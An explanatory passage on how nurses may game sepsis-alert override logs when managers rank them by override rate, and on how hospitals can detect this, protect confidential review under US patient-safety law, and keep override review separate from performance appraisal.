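Clinicians who think managers will use the log against them can change what they click without changing what they do. Suppose nurses dismiss 60 of every 100 sepsis alerts and notify a physician about the other 40. A manager then starts ranking nurses by override rate, and the nurses click "will notify" on 20 of the alerts they would have dismissed, but don't call anyone. The override rate falls from 60% to 40%, while the patients get the same care. A developer who retrains the model on these clicks will count those 20 dismissals as agreement with the alerts.

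A hospital can look for this by comparing clicks with actions. In the example, the share of "will notify" responses that led to treatment would drop from 50% to 33%. A drop could also mean that the alerts had become less accurate, so someone would still have to ask the nurses. The nurses would need a reason to answer honestly.

In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects the confidentiality of analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects and studies such reports. Lawyers generally cannot obtain these analyses for a malpractice case. The protection does not cover original records such as the patient's chart, and it probably would not cover a log that the software keeps in the ordinary course of care. A nurse can therefore speak freely to reviewers about why she dismissed an alert, but the record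 that she dismissed it may still be used in court. Because the review is confidential, patients could learn less about what went wrong, so the hospital should tell them the facts separately.

Separating override review from performance management addresses the ranking problem more directly. The reviewers would not report to the nurses' managers, and nobody would use override rates in appraisals, since a careful nurse and a careless one can have the same rate. Reviewers would still have to act if they found that a clinician had repeatedly dismissed correct alerts about obviously ill patients. The hospital should define that exception before launch and base it on reviewed cases, so that staff know a high override rate alone will not get them into trouble.

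Access rules support this separation but cannot replace it. Routine reports can use codes instead of names, and the hospital can require a second person's approval before anybody links a code to a nurse. This works in a large department, but on a ward with one nurse on duty at night, anyone who sees the time of an alert knows who answered it. Reports for small teams should therefore combine several weeks or wards.
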